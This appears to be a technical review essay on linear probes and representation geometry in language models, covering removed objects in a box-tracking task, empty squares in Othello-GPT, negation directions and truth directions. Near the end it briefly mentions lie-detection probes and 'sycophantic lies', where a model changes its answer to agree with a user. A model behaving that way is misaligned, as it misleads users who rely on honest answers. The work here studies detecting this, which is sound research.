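A class vector doesn't always point towards the region where the activations of its class lie. The more natural reading of the same geometry assumes that it does. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this reading when it treats antipodal probe vectors for "above" and "below" as a match between opposite meanings and opposite directions.

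In the earlier three-state example, the maximum-margin class vectors show the same pattern as in the box study, yet the activations for present and removed lie in almost the same direction from those for never present. The model in the box study could therefore encode present and removed as similar states, as the hypothesis predicts, even though their class vectors are opposed. The average activations for the three labels could show whether it does, which the class vectors can't.

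The near right angle with the never-present vector adds little information, because it largely follows from the opposition between the present and removed vectors if those two are similar in length and all three vectors average to roughly zero.

There is also a problem with the premise about history. Because the labels come from the current phrase alone, nothing in the label "removed" depends on whether the object was there before. The wording of the phrase is enough to determine the label:

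| Wording before the box number | Label of the pair |
|---|---|
| The jar is in Box … | present |
| Put the jar into Box … | present |
| Remove the jar from Box … | removed |
| Move the jar in Box … | removed |
| Move the jar in Box 1 to Box … | present |

The preposition alone can't distinguish a description from the start of a move, because "in" comes before the box number in both. Tang and colleagues found that moves were not the main source of confusion at the box number, so the probes must also pick up the verb. A probe that combines the object, the verb, the preposition and the box number could give every correct answer without any information about what the box contained earlier. The opposed vectors may then reflect a contrast between putting in and taking out, or just between two groups of words, rather than between two states of an object.

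### Which subspace contains the removal signal

Tang and colleagues give two versions of the nesting claim. In the appendix text, they conclude that a low-dimensional subspace already present in the "does not exist" vectors captures the "removed" vectors well. In the figure captions for both models, they write that the removal signal is in a subspace of "exist".

Both could be true at once. Suppose there are only two pairs, with these class vectors:

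| Pair | Present | Removed | Never present |
|---|---|---|---|
| candle, Box 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| spoon, Box 1 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Within each pair, the present and removed vectors point in opposite directions, and the never-present vector is at a right angle to both. But across the two pairs, the vectors for each class span the whole plane, so the removed vectors lie in the span of the present vectors and in the span of the never-present vectors.

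The two versions differ in how much they would add to the cosines. If removed and present have a cosine of −0.9 in every pair, each removed vector keeps at least 90% of its length when projected onto the span of all the present vectors, because that span contains its near-opposite. The version in the captions therefore largely repeats the finding that the vectors are antipodal. It also holds in reverse, since each present vector keeps at least 90% of its length in the span of the removed ones. That is overlap, and it gives no reason to call one subspace the container of the other. (The ratios in the study would be lower, because the test keeps only components that hold half the variance.)

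The version in the text would be more informative, because removed and never present are nearly perpendicular within each pair. Its evidence is that one reconstruction ratio is larger than the other. But never present also needs more components than removed, and that difference in rank would make the same ratio larger even without nesting. Tang and colleagues treat the order of the ranks as further support for nesting, but it may fully explain why the ratios differ.

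Removed has the lowest rank of the classes, although it is the rarest label and noise from small samples would usually raise a class's rank. This could mean that the model encodes removal more similarly across objects than it encodes presence. But noise raises the rank only if it spreads over many directions. If activations at the box number vary mainly along a few directions in early layers, noisy class vectors could also have a low rank.

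### What a reanalysis could settle

The probe accuracies don't depend on the disputed geometry. In early layers of both models, a weighted sum of the activation at a box number usually distinguishes a phrase that puts the object into the box from one that takes it out. The two class vectors are also opposed in both models, which differ in size and training. It is still unclear how much of this opposition the training procedure produces, and whether the subspaces are nested at all.

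Tang and colleagues don't report centring or comparing their results with shuffled labels or random subspaces. Centring would remove any shared shift, and shuffled labels would measure the baseline for two rare classes. That baseline could be as low as −0.8. A constant bias from rare labels wouldn't explain why the opposition in CodeLlama is strongest at particular layers, but changes in the length of activations might. Repeating the run for 50 passes on activations scaled to equal length would separate these effects.

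Testing the nesting claim requires comparing reconstruction ratios at fixed ranks with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. Park and colleagues used both centring and a baseline of the same rank, so neither is unusual.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used a stricter procedure to study how three models represent quantities in addition and multiplication, such as digits and carries. They built each quantity's subspace from its class averages and kept only directions that separated the averages more strongly than the 99th percentile of 1,000 runs with shuffled labels. This test would be a better way to set the rank of the box subspaces than the 50% threshold. They counted two subspaces as overlapping only if the smallest angle between them was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for 1,000 random pairs of the same ranks.

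Between 78% and 91% of their pairs beat random subspaces, so this test is easy to pass. Many of these quantities depend on the same digits, and a probe for one can succeed by detecting another. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and checked whether the geometric shape they had found, such as a helix, still stood out. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not grow afterward, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related quantities.

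In the box task, the related quantities are the object, the box and the wording of the operation. The wording determines the label in the current texts, so removing the directions for the verb and preposition would leave little for the probes to find and wouldn't be a fair test. New texts could separate the wording from the label. Training the probes on "Remove the jar from Box 2" and testing them on "Take the jar out of Box 2" would show whether they depend on particular words. Texts in which a jar is removed from a box it was never in would show whether the object's history matters.

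The analysis should also cover the object token. Tang and colleagues found in their interventions that the model uses the removal signal at that token, not the one at the box number. The geometry they published describes the box-number signal, which seems to have no effect on whether the model names a removed object.

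## Other forms of absence: empty squares and negated statements

A candle can be missing from Box 2 because nobody ever put it there or because somebody took it out. A text can also deny that it is there, as in "The candle is not in Box 2". The statement "The candle is in Box 2" is false in all three cases. When the text describes a removal or a denial, it mentions the candle, so the model can add a signal at that token. If the candle was never in the box, the text may not mention the candle and the box together, and then no token is an obvious place for such a signal.

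The box study covers the first two cases. A small model trained on a board game shows more clearly how a model encodes things that never happened, and two studies from 2026 examine negated statements in ordinary language models.

### Why "black" and "white" were the wrong labels

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. Each move adds a disc and turns over every row of opposing discs enclosed between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Discs stay on the board, so an occupied square never becomes empty again.

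*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal Othello moves from only lists of earlier moves. It has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, and each token names the square where a player puts a disc. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

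Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023) gave a simpler explanation. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colours when it was White's. The model predicts both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour.

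A simplified version with two numbers shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let *a* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is:

| Disc | Player to move | *a* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| black | White | −1 | −1 |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 |
| white | White | +1 | −1 |

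If the four cases are equally common, the black discs and the white discs both average (0, 0). The theorem from LEACE then implies that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *a* and *t*, but a linear probe needs labels that follow *a* directly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) therefore used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Its linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for "black", "white" and "empty". Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own model for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) and got almost the same figures, 99.5% and about 76%.

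The 75% comes mostly from empty squares. After *k* moves, 60 − *k* squares are empty, which averages about 46% of the board over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 73%.

Nanda's original post also compares two probes, one trained on the odd moves, when Black usually plays, and the other on the even moves. Both used the labels black, white and empty. For each probe, Nanda subtracted the class vector for white from the one for black, and the post describes the two resulting directions as "nearly negations of each other". Each probe worked fairly well on the other player's moves when Nanda swapped its black and white outputs.

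On odd moves a black disc is "mine", and on even moves it is "yours". The encoding direction stays the same while the labels switch ends, so these antipodal vectors are evidence of one shared axis and don't correspond to two opposite states of the disc. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, found that the vectors for "black to play" and "white to play" are also nearly opposite, but this is weaker evidence because a two-class probe always has opposed vectors after centring.

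Nanda's post turns each probe's three class vectors into two directions. The first is black minus white, and the second is empty minus the average of black and white. Adding the same vector to all three class vectors changes neither direction. The second direction is exactly 1.5 times the centred class vector for "empty", so the two have the same cosine similarity with any other vector.

### "Empty" means "not played"

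The model can easily compute which squares are empty, because a square outside the centre is empty if and only if its token has not yet appeared. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses this. When an attention head in the first layer attends to a move, it adds a vector to the current activation, in a direction set by the model's weights. The researchers computed this "played" vector for each of the 60 playable squares and compared it with the probe's class vector for "empty" on the same square. The average cosine was −0.862, an angle of about 150 degrees.

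Their formula picks one of the eight heads for each square, but this selection can't explain such a value, because random vectors in 512 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.04 in magnitude. The comparison is also more informative than a cosine between two classes of the same probe, because only one of the vectors comes from the probe. The tendency of class vectors to sum to zero therefore can't have produced the opposition.

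The timing also fits, since probe accuracy at distinguishing empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% right after it, before the rest of the first layer had run.

The model adds a signal when a player fills a square, and apparently doesn't need to add anything for a square that stays empty. The class vector for "empty" points opposite to the one for "played" because the "empty" score has to fall when the "played" signal appears. This reversal is in the probe's vectors and gives no reason to think that the activation moves in the opposite direction for an empty square. The vectors would be the same if empty squares sat at 0 along the "played" direction and filled squares at 1.

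Nanda and colleagues then used the "empty" vector to erase discs. They added a multiple of it to the activation at every layer and checked whether the model's top predictions matched the legal moves on the board without that disc. Each legal move the model left out and each illegal move it included counted as an error. Across 1,000 test positions, erasing cut the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Changing a disc's owner with the "mine" and "yours" vectors cut it from 2.72 to 0.10.

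The "empty" vector is nearly opposite to the "played" vector, so adding it largely cancels the signal that a player filled the square. The model then behaves as though nobody had played there, not as though a piece had been removed, which never happens in the training games.

Baldwin made the reverse edit, adding a disc to a square that nobody had played on, and got almost ideal predictions in individual examples by changing a single layer. Other edits also affected squares they were not meant to change. For example, changing the disc on the corner square A1 from white to black also changed B2, its diagonal neighbour, because the probe's vectors for neighbouring squares are not at right angles. Baldwin notes that either the model or the probe could be the cause, since the states of neighbouring squares are correlated in the games.

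Hazineh and colleagues also found that replacing the encoded board at one layer at a time changed the model's predictions mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Replacing it at either of the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. In a one-layer model, a linear probe could read the board quite well, but the model's choice of moves didn't depend on what the probe read.

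### How much of the board the move list gives away

A probe can reach a high accuracy because its target is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a "floor", the accuracy that a classifier reaches from simple features of the input without using the model. For Othello, the features include whether a square has been played, by which player and how long ago, but nothing about discs that turned over. Garg then reports how much of the gap between the floor and the highest possible score the probe closes:

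(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The old linear probe did worse than a classifier that ignored the model. The new one closed nearly the whole gap, so a linear probe can read the effect of turned discs from the activations. Garg also found that adding the activations to a linear classifier's simple features raised its accuracy by 0.18 for the relative labels and lowered it by 0.001 for black, white and empty.

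The floor is much more accurate for empty squares than for the other two labels. Under the old labels, it gets about 64% of occupied squares right. Its overall accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64 = 0.81, so it must get nearly every empty square right. It can do this because one of its features is whether anyone has played on the square. Accuracy on empty squares is therefore no evidence that the model computes anything beyond a list of past moves. The evidence for a "not played" direction comes from the cosine with the model's own weights and from the erasing test.

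### Discs that turn over and discs that disappear

In ordinary Othello, the closest thing to removing a disc is flipping it to the other player's colour. Nanda and colleagues trained another probe to detect which discs had flipped on the current move. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 97% in the later layers. They then subtracted the probe's "flipped" vector for discs that had just flipped. The average number of errors, counted against the board with that disc flipped back, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

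The model thus encodes both an event and the resulting state, and the event affects its predictions. This encoding of the event resembles the removal signal in the box study, which probes can read in the phrase describing the removal but not in later phrases. In both cases, the evidence is consistent with the model adding a marker when something changes.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on a mixture of two games with different rules, then trained separate probes for each game. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed row turn over. In DelFlank, the enclosed discs are removed from the board, so a square can be empty because nobody has played there or because its disc was removed.

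| Compared with ordinary Othello | Average cosine of matching class vectors | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 at most layers |
| Random vectors | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The last column shows the cosines after rotating one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even random vectors to a cosine of 0.68, so 0.90 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

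The "empty" vectors were nearly identical in ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues explain that playing on a square fills it permanently in both games. The cosine with ordinary Othello was lower for DelFlank, where discs can disappear, but DelFlank also has a different starting position and different rules about where a player may move, so any of these differences could be responsible. Despite the lower cosine, vectors from the ordinary game changed the model's predictions in DelFlank nearly as well as DelFlank's own vectors did.

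Their probes label both squares that were never filled and squares that lost their disc as "empty". A probe with four classes (mine, theirs, never filled and emptied) could test whether the model represents the two kinds of empty square differently. In one respect, this would test removal better than the box task does, because no word such as "remove" reveals the label, so the model has to infer from the rules which discs disappear.

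### What happens at the word "not"

To handle negation, a model has to combine the meanings of words, at least to some extent. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" doesn't suggest any particular answer, and "amphibian" suggests the wrong one. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways a model might do this. The model could suppress the words related to amphibians and leave the other animals, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours words such as "mammal".

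They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not". Six open-weight models ranked the right answer above the wrong one for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts, but for only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still shifted the balance towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, so the models detected the negation, but something else outweighed it.

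Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the concept whether or not the prompt negates it. From a chosen layer onwards, they blocked this by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These gains are for the best layer in each model, so they may be slightly too high.

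To find out how the models handle negation correctly, the researchers first compared activations at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", with and without "not". By layer 4, a single direction separated the two almost perfectly. The activation for "not Y" is roughly the activation for Y plus a fixed vector. This vector marks Y as negated but doesn't yet specify what the thing is instead.

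The next step happens at the end of the prompt, mainly around layer 14. The researchers translated the output of each attention step at this position into the words it makes more or less likely. The output promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model checked the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words at each layer from 10 to 18. At least one promoted word fitted "not Y" in more than 80% of examples, and at least one suppressed word was related to Y in more than 30%. The researchers conclude that models use both methods and rely more on construction.

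The comparison is rough because one suitable word among 90 is enough to count as construction, and that word may come from the rest of the prompt. For example, a question about states of matter makes "solid" more likely even without "not gas". Many more words fit "not Y" than are related to Y, so chance matches are also more likely for construction. The experiments are stronger evidence that both mechanisms are present than they are for the size of the difference between them.

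### Adding a negation and taking it away

If negation is a vector added to an activation, we should be able to insert or delete it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tried this while six models translated short sentences. They wrote 350 sentence pairs in each of four languages, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". From 150 pairs per language, they computed the average difference between the negated and affirmative activations. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token of the source sentence at one layer.

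A trial counted as a success only if the translation's polarity changed, the rest of its content stayed the same, and the output was still fluent enough and in the right language. On the 100 test pairs per language, these were the average success rates over the six models:

| Source language | Adding negation | Removing negation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 89% |
| Vietnamese | 84% | 90% |
| French | 83% | 97% |
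| Chinese | 96% | 96% |

Random directions typically succeeded 0% of the time. Whether adding or removing negation worked better depended on the language. Adding worked better for English in five of the six models, and removing worked better for French in all six. The weakest result was 60%, for adding negation to French sentences in Qwen3-4B.

The difference was more consistent for 216 longer sentences from a standard translation test. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models in the four languages, using only the direction from the short English sentences, and removing negation worked more often than adding it in all 12 cases. Averaged over the languages, the rates for adding and removing were 93% and 99% in Gemma-3-4B, 87% and 98% in Qwen3.5-9B, and 68% and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removal is possibly easier because an added negation needs a suitable place in a complicated sentence, while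 deleting one leaves an ordinary affirmative sentence.

The direction also applies to negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, the models translated a negated Chinese sentence using a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. Directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, and a direction from one language often worked on sentences in another.

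These results do not establish that "true" and "false" are opposite directions, because a contrast between two states always gives one line, and moving along it in either direction tends to turn one state into the other. The experiment would look the same whether affirmative sentences were at 0 and negated ones at 1, or at −1 and +1. Distinguishing the two layouts requires a third reference point, such as a phrase that neither affirms nor denies anything.

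Nguyen and colleagues' second method gives some evidence for a marker, though it is not decisive. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary, each with its own direction. In each of three models they found a single feature that could add or remove negation about as well as the full direction in most languages. In Gemma-3-4B this feature is active at negation words, in Llama-3.1-8B at words inside a negated phrase, and in Qwen3.5-9B at both. All three features are mostly inactive in affirmative sentences, as a marker would be. However, they searched only for features that are more active in negated sentences, so they would have missed a matching feature for affirmation.

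### Never, no longer and not

The evidence supports different descriptions for the three kinds of absence:

| Kind of absence | Reversed direction | Added marker | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happened (empty square) | In the probe's vector, which opposes "played" | None needed, because "played" has the marker | No evidence |
| Happened and was undone (removed object) | In the probe's vectors for present and removed | Likely, in the phrase that describes the removal | Probe vectors alone can't show it |
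| Stated to be false ("not Y") | Possible, but two states can't show it | Yes, at the end of the negated phrase | Yes, but found less often than construction |

Opposed probe vectors therefore appear both for an empty square, where the model seems to add nothing, and for a removed object, where it probably adds something, so finding them doesn't show which case applies. A marker for removal may also differ from one for negation, because "Remove the candle from Box 2" implies that the candle was there, while "The candle is not in Box 2" leaves open whether it ever was.

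These comparisons combine results from different models, tokens and methods, so the cosines in one study can't be compared directly with those in another. The box task could cover all three cases if some texts also included denials. Researchers could then measure how the activation at the box number changes between "The candle is in Box 2", "Remove the candle from Box 2" and "The candle is not in Box 2", using a phrase about a different object to represent the case where the candle was never present. If removal and denial shifted the activation in the same direction, the model would probably be using a general signal for absence. If only removal produced a distinct shift, the signal would be more specific to the event, or at least to the verb that describes it.

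## One direction, an opposed pair or a subspace: how to tell them apart

The linear representation hypothesis, as Park and colleagues formalise it, defines a concept through counterfactual pairs. A pair has only two members, so the difference between them always gives a single direction. Three states give two independent differences, and these can relate to each other in several ways. Four simple layouts are listed here with every position measured from never present, which is therefore at (0, 0):

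| Layout | Present | Removed | Dimensions | Cosine of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: signed axis | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| B: shared part plus marker | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.71 |
| C: separate directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| D: symmetric triangle | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 0.5 |

On the signed axis, removal is the opposite of presence. In the marker layout, a removed object has the same signal as a present one, plus an extra one. With separate directions, the present and removed states share no signal. In the triangle, all three states are equally far from each other. This happens, for example, if each state, including never present, has its own signal, and the three signals are equally strong and at right angles.

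The signed axis differs in kind from the other layouts because its three points lie on a line. In the marker layout, separate directions and the triangle, the three points don't lie on a line, and stretching and shearing the space can turn any such set of points into any other. These three layouts therefore differ only in lengths and angles. The marker layout and separate directions even form the same right-angled triangle, with the right angle at "present" in the marker layout and at "never present" in separate directions.

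### Applying a two-state probe to the third state

The most useful test is to train a probe on present and never-present cases only, then apply it to removed ones. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions, so that the probe reads along the line from never present to present. If we rescale its scores so that never present averages 0 and present averages 1, the average score for removed is

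t = (r · p) / (p · p)

where p and r are the shifts from never present to present and removed. The table assumes that the averages for never present and present are four standard deviations apart and that the probe's threshold is halfway between them:

| Layout | Average score of removed | Share labelled present | AUROC, removed against never present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed axis | −1 | 0% | 0.002 |
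| Shared part plus marker | 1 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Separate directions | 0 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Triangle | 0.5 | 50% | 0.92 |

With either the signed axis or separate directions, the probe labels nearly all removed objects as never present. Only the signed axis gives removed objects scores well below those of never-present ones, so we can distinguish the two cases by the probe's scores but not by its labels.

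A second check is to train a probe on present and removed states, then use it to score never-present states. In the marker layout, never-present states get the same average score as present states, because the probe's score depends only on the marker, which both lack. In the other three layouts, never-present states score on average halfway between present and removed states.

Uneven noise can make the test misleading. If the layout has separate directions and the noise on the two axes has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the best probe cancels noise by using weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Removed objects then score −0.8 on average, almost as if they were on a signed axis. With a correlation of −0.8, the weights become (1, 0.8) and removed objects score 0.8 on average, almost as in the marker layout. Using the difference between the class averages instead of the trained weights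 avoids this problem.

On an exact signed axis, the removed state scores −1 whatever the probe's weights are, because reversing a vector reverses its score. A score far from −1 therefore rules out a signed axis, but a score near −1 doesn't prove there is one.

### Counting dimensions and reversing a direction

The differences between the three averages have rank 1 on the signed axis and rank 2 in the other layouts. Averages estimated from real data never lie exactly on a line, so the useful measure is how much of their spread falls outside the main direction. If the three states are weighted equally, the second direction holds 0% of the spread for the signed axis, 25% for the marker layout and for separate directions, and 50% for the triangle.

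Rank alone is misleading when the marker is weak. If the marker is a fifth as long as the shared part, the second direction holds 3% of the spread, so the three averages appear to lie on a line. But present and removed are then on the same side of never present, and the transfer score is 1 instead of −1. Identifying a signed axis therefore requires both a rank close to 1 and a transfer score close to −1.

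To check whether a small second direction is real, a researcher can find it in half of the texts and see whether the averages from the other half still differ along it. The study by Tang and colleagues has only about 26 removals for each pair of object and box, so this would be difficult for a single pair. Pooling many pairs would help, after subtracting the effects of the object and the box.

Another test reverses an activation's component along the present direction, again measured from never present. On the signed axis, this swaps present and removed. In the other layouts, it moves present from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), where no state lies. A classifier that picks the nearest average would then change its label from present to never present. With separate directions, the reversal doesn't affect removed objects.

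### Why class vectors alone cannot decide

The maximum-margin class vectors, which a long training run approaches, follow a simple rule if the three averages form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. Each class vector is perpendicular to the side that joins the other two averages. The angle between the vectors for present and removed is then 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle at never present. Their cosine is therefore exactly the negative of the cosine between the two shifts:

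| Layout | Class vectors after one training step | Maximum-margin class vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Signed axis | −1 | −1 |
| Marker as long as the shared part | −0.32 | −0.71 |
| Marker one fifth as long | +0.84 | −0.98 |
| Separate directions | −0.80 | 0 |
| Triangle | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A cosine near −1 can thus come from shifts that point in opposite directions or from shifts that are almost parallel. The cosine is even harder to interpret because it also depends on training time. After one step, separate directions look more opposed than the full-length marker layout, but after a long run they look less opposed.

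The weak marker also reproduces the rest of the geometry in the box study. Its class vectors are (1, −5) for present, (0, 5) for removed and (−1, 0) for never present. The never-present vector is nearly at a right angle to both of the others (its cosine is −0.20 with present and 0 with removed). Tang and colleagues' cosines therefore fit two layouts that imply opposite results for removed objects in the transfer test.

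### True statements and their negations

Truth is a harder case because a statement can be affirmative or negated as well as true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China" with versions that contain "not", and found the axis that separates true from false in each set. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the two axes pointed in opposite directions. Over later layers, they rotated to a right angle and then aligned.

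Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers encode something like close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Association goes with truth in the affirmative statements and against it in the negated ones. Later layers add a more general truth feature, whose sign doesn't depend on "not". If the general feature contributes g to the difference between true and false, and association contributes s at a right angle to it, the differences are

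t_A = (g, s) for affirmative statements
t_N = (g, −s) for negated statements

and their cosine is (g² − s²)/(g² + s²). With only association, g is 0 and the cosine is −1. With equal contributions it is 0, and with only the general feature it is 1. Two features of changing strength are enough to produce all three stages.

Text probability behaves much as the association feature should. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

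*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses two directions to explain why lie detectors trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. The general direction is proportional to t_A + t_N, which is (2g, 0) in the notation above, and the polarity-sensitive direction is proportional to t_A − t_N, which is (0, 2s). A summary of the paper reports that a classifier based on these directions was 95% accurate at telling lies from honest answers in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. When a reader asked whether the general direction was itself a combination of simpler features, the reply was that the experiments couldn't rule this out.

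In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran the transfer test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

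Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.1 for the general one. If those two directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is roughly −0.6. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, both shares were about 0.33, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage, not a universal property of truth directions.

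In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) reports a cosine of −0.415 between t_A and t_N at layer 14 of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The axis from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. If both sets were equally well separated and the noise were the same in all directions, a cosine of −0.415 would give an AUROC of about 0.19 on the negated statements, so the reversal was stronger than expected from the ordinary cosine.

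Vicidomini also ran a singular value decomposition on true-false differences from both kinds of sentence, without polarity labels. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. This follows from the formula, because a negative cosine means that s is larger than g, so the differences vary most along the polarity-sensitive direction. In a layer where the cosine is positive, the same method should find the general direction first.

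The box task has the same structure. In the earlier three-state example, the shifts to present and removed had a cosine of 0.97 because both included a strong signal that the object and the box had been mentioned. But when the shifts are measured from a neutral mention, such as "The candle is beside Box 2", the same activations form a perfect signed axis. A test of the four layouts therefore needs a never-present case that mentions both the object and the box. Otherwise a strong mention signal will favour the marker layout whatever the operation does.

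### General and specific directions

Newer work on truth describes many directions rather than two. Ying and colleagues tested statements that were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within fiction or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on one of these five types worked well on the others but almost failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data sets worked on all of them, so Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction.

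Suppose truth shifts the activation by (1, 3, 0) in one domain and (1, 0, 3) in another. The cosine between the shifts is 0.1, so a probe along the first shift would hardly work in the second domain. But the first coordinate alone carries the truth signal in both domains. The transfer test can therefore suggest separate directions even if the present and removed states share a weak common component.

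However, joint training can succeed even when the domains share no direction. For example, shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) are orthogonal, but a probe along (1, 1) gives both a score of 3. Whenever the shifts in different domains are linearly independent, some direction orders the class averages correctly in all of them. Similarly, a probe can separate "present or removed" from "never present" in every layout except the signed axis. A direction that also works in a domain left out of training would be better evidence that the model has a general one. The transfer between the five basic types comes closer to this standard than the joint probe does.

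Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that don't generalise. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove the directions shared by all domains, then those shared by only some. Probes trained on what remained were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. In a second experiment, they used LEACE to erase one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains but now transferred to some domains and failed in others. This is good evidence that some parts of the truth representation generalise more widely than others. The number of directions removed is less informative, because repeated removal can take out many more dimensions than a concept needs.

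The number of dimensions truth seems to need also depends on the test sentences. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini found an AUROC of 0.938 for a single axis and 0.989 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of harder and more varied statements, the AUROCs were 0.638 and 0.841. The average gap fell from 0.094 to 0.016 when the last token was the answer itself instead of a full stop. Vicidomini attributes this to the probe partly detecting which word was there in that case, since a word's identity can give a clean single direction that has little to do with truth.

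Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, extended the problem to three states by adding statements that are neither true nor false for a model because they concern invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained separate yes-or-no probes for true, false and neither on 16 models. The vectors for true and false were not exact opposites (their cosine was above −1). Their effective rank, which would be 1 for a single axis and 2 for two equally important dimensions, was 1.73 for one type of probe and 1.93 for the other.

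Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that true and false aren't simple opposites. For two vectors of equal length, though, the effective rank only restates the cosine. Under the usual definition, which uses the entropy of the singular values, an effective rank of 1.73 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.8, and 1.93 to about −0.5, the cosine between vectors from the center of an equilateral triangle to two of its corners. Noise would also pull the cosine away from −1, so comparing probes trained on separate halves of the data would help show how much of the difference is noise.

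Statements with invented names are more direct evidence against a signed axis with "neither" in the middle. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled them true or false, whereas a signed axis would put them in between. This may be because the invented names produce their own signal, which the probe picks up by accident.

### Is a direction and its reverse one concept or two?

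One direction along a line can have a meaning even if the opposite direction has none. "Present" and "removed" could be opposite ends of one quantity, or "removed" could have its own direction and the reverse of "present" could have no meaning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that a neuron in a model's multi-layer perceptron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If the activation changes sign, the neuron adds a vector in the opposite direction. A single neuron can therefore write only along one axis, whatever its positive and negative activations represent.

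In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two parts, a gate and an input. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that each part can be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have different functions. With the common SwiGLU gate, which preserves the sign of the value it receives, the neuron writes along its output direction if the two parts have the same sign and in the opposite direction if they don't. Two different functions can therefore share one direction, even if we separate positive from negative activations.

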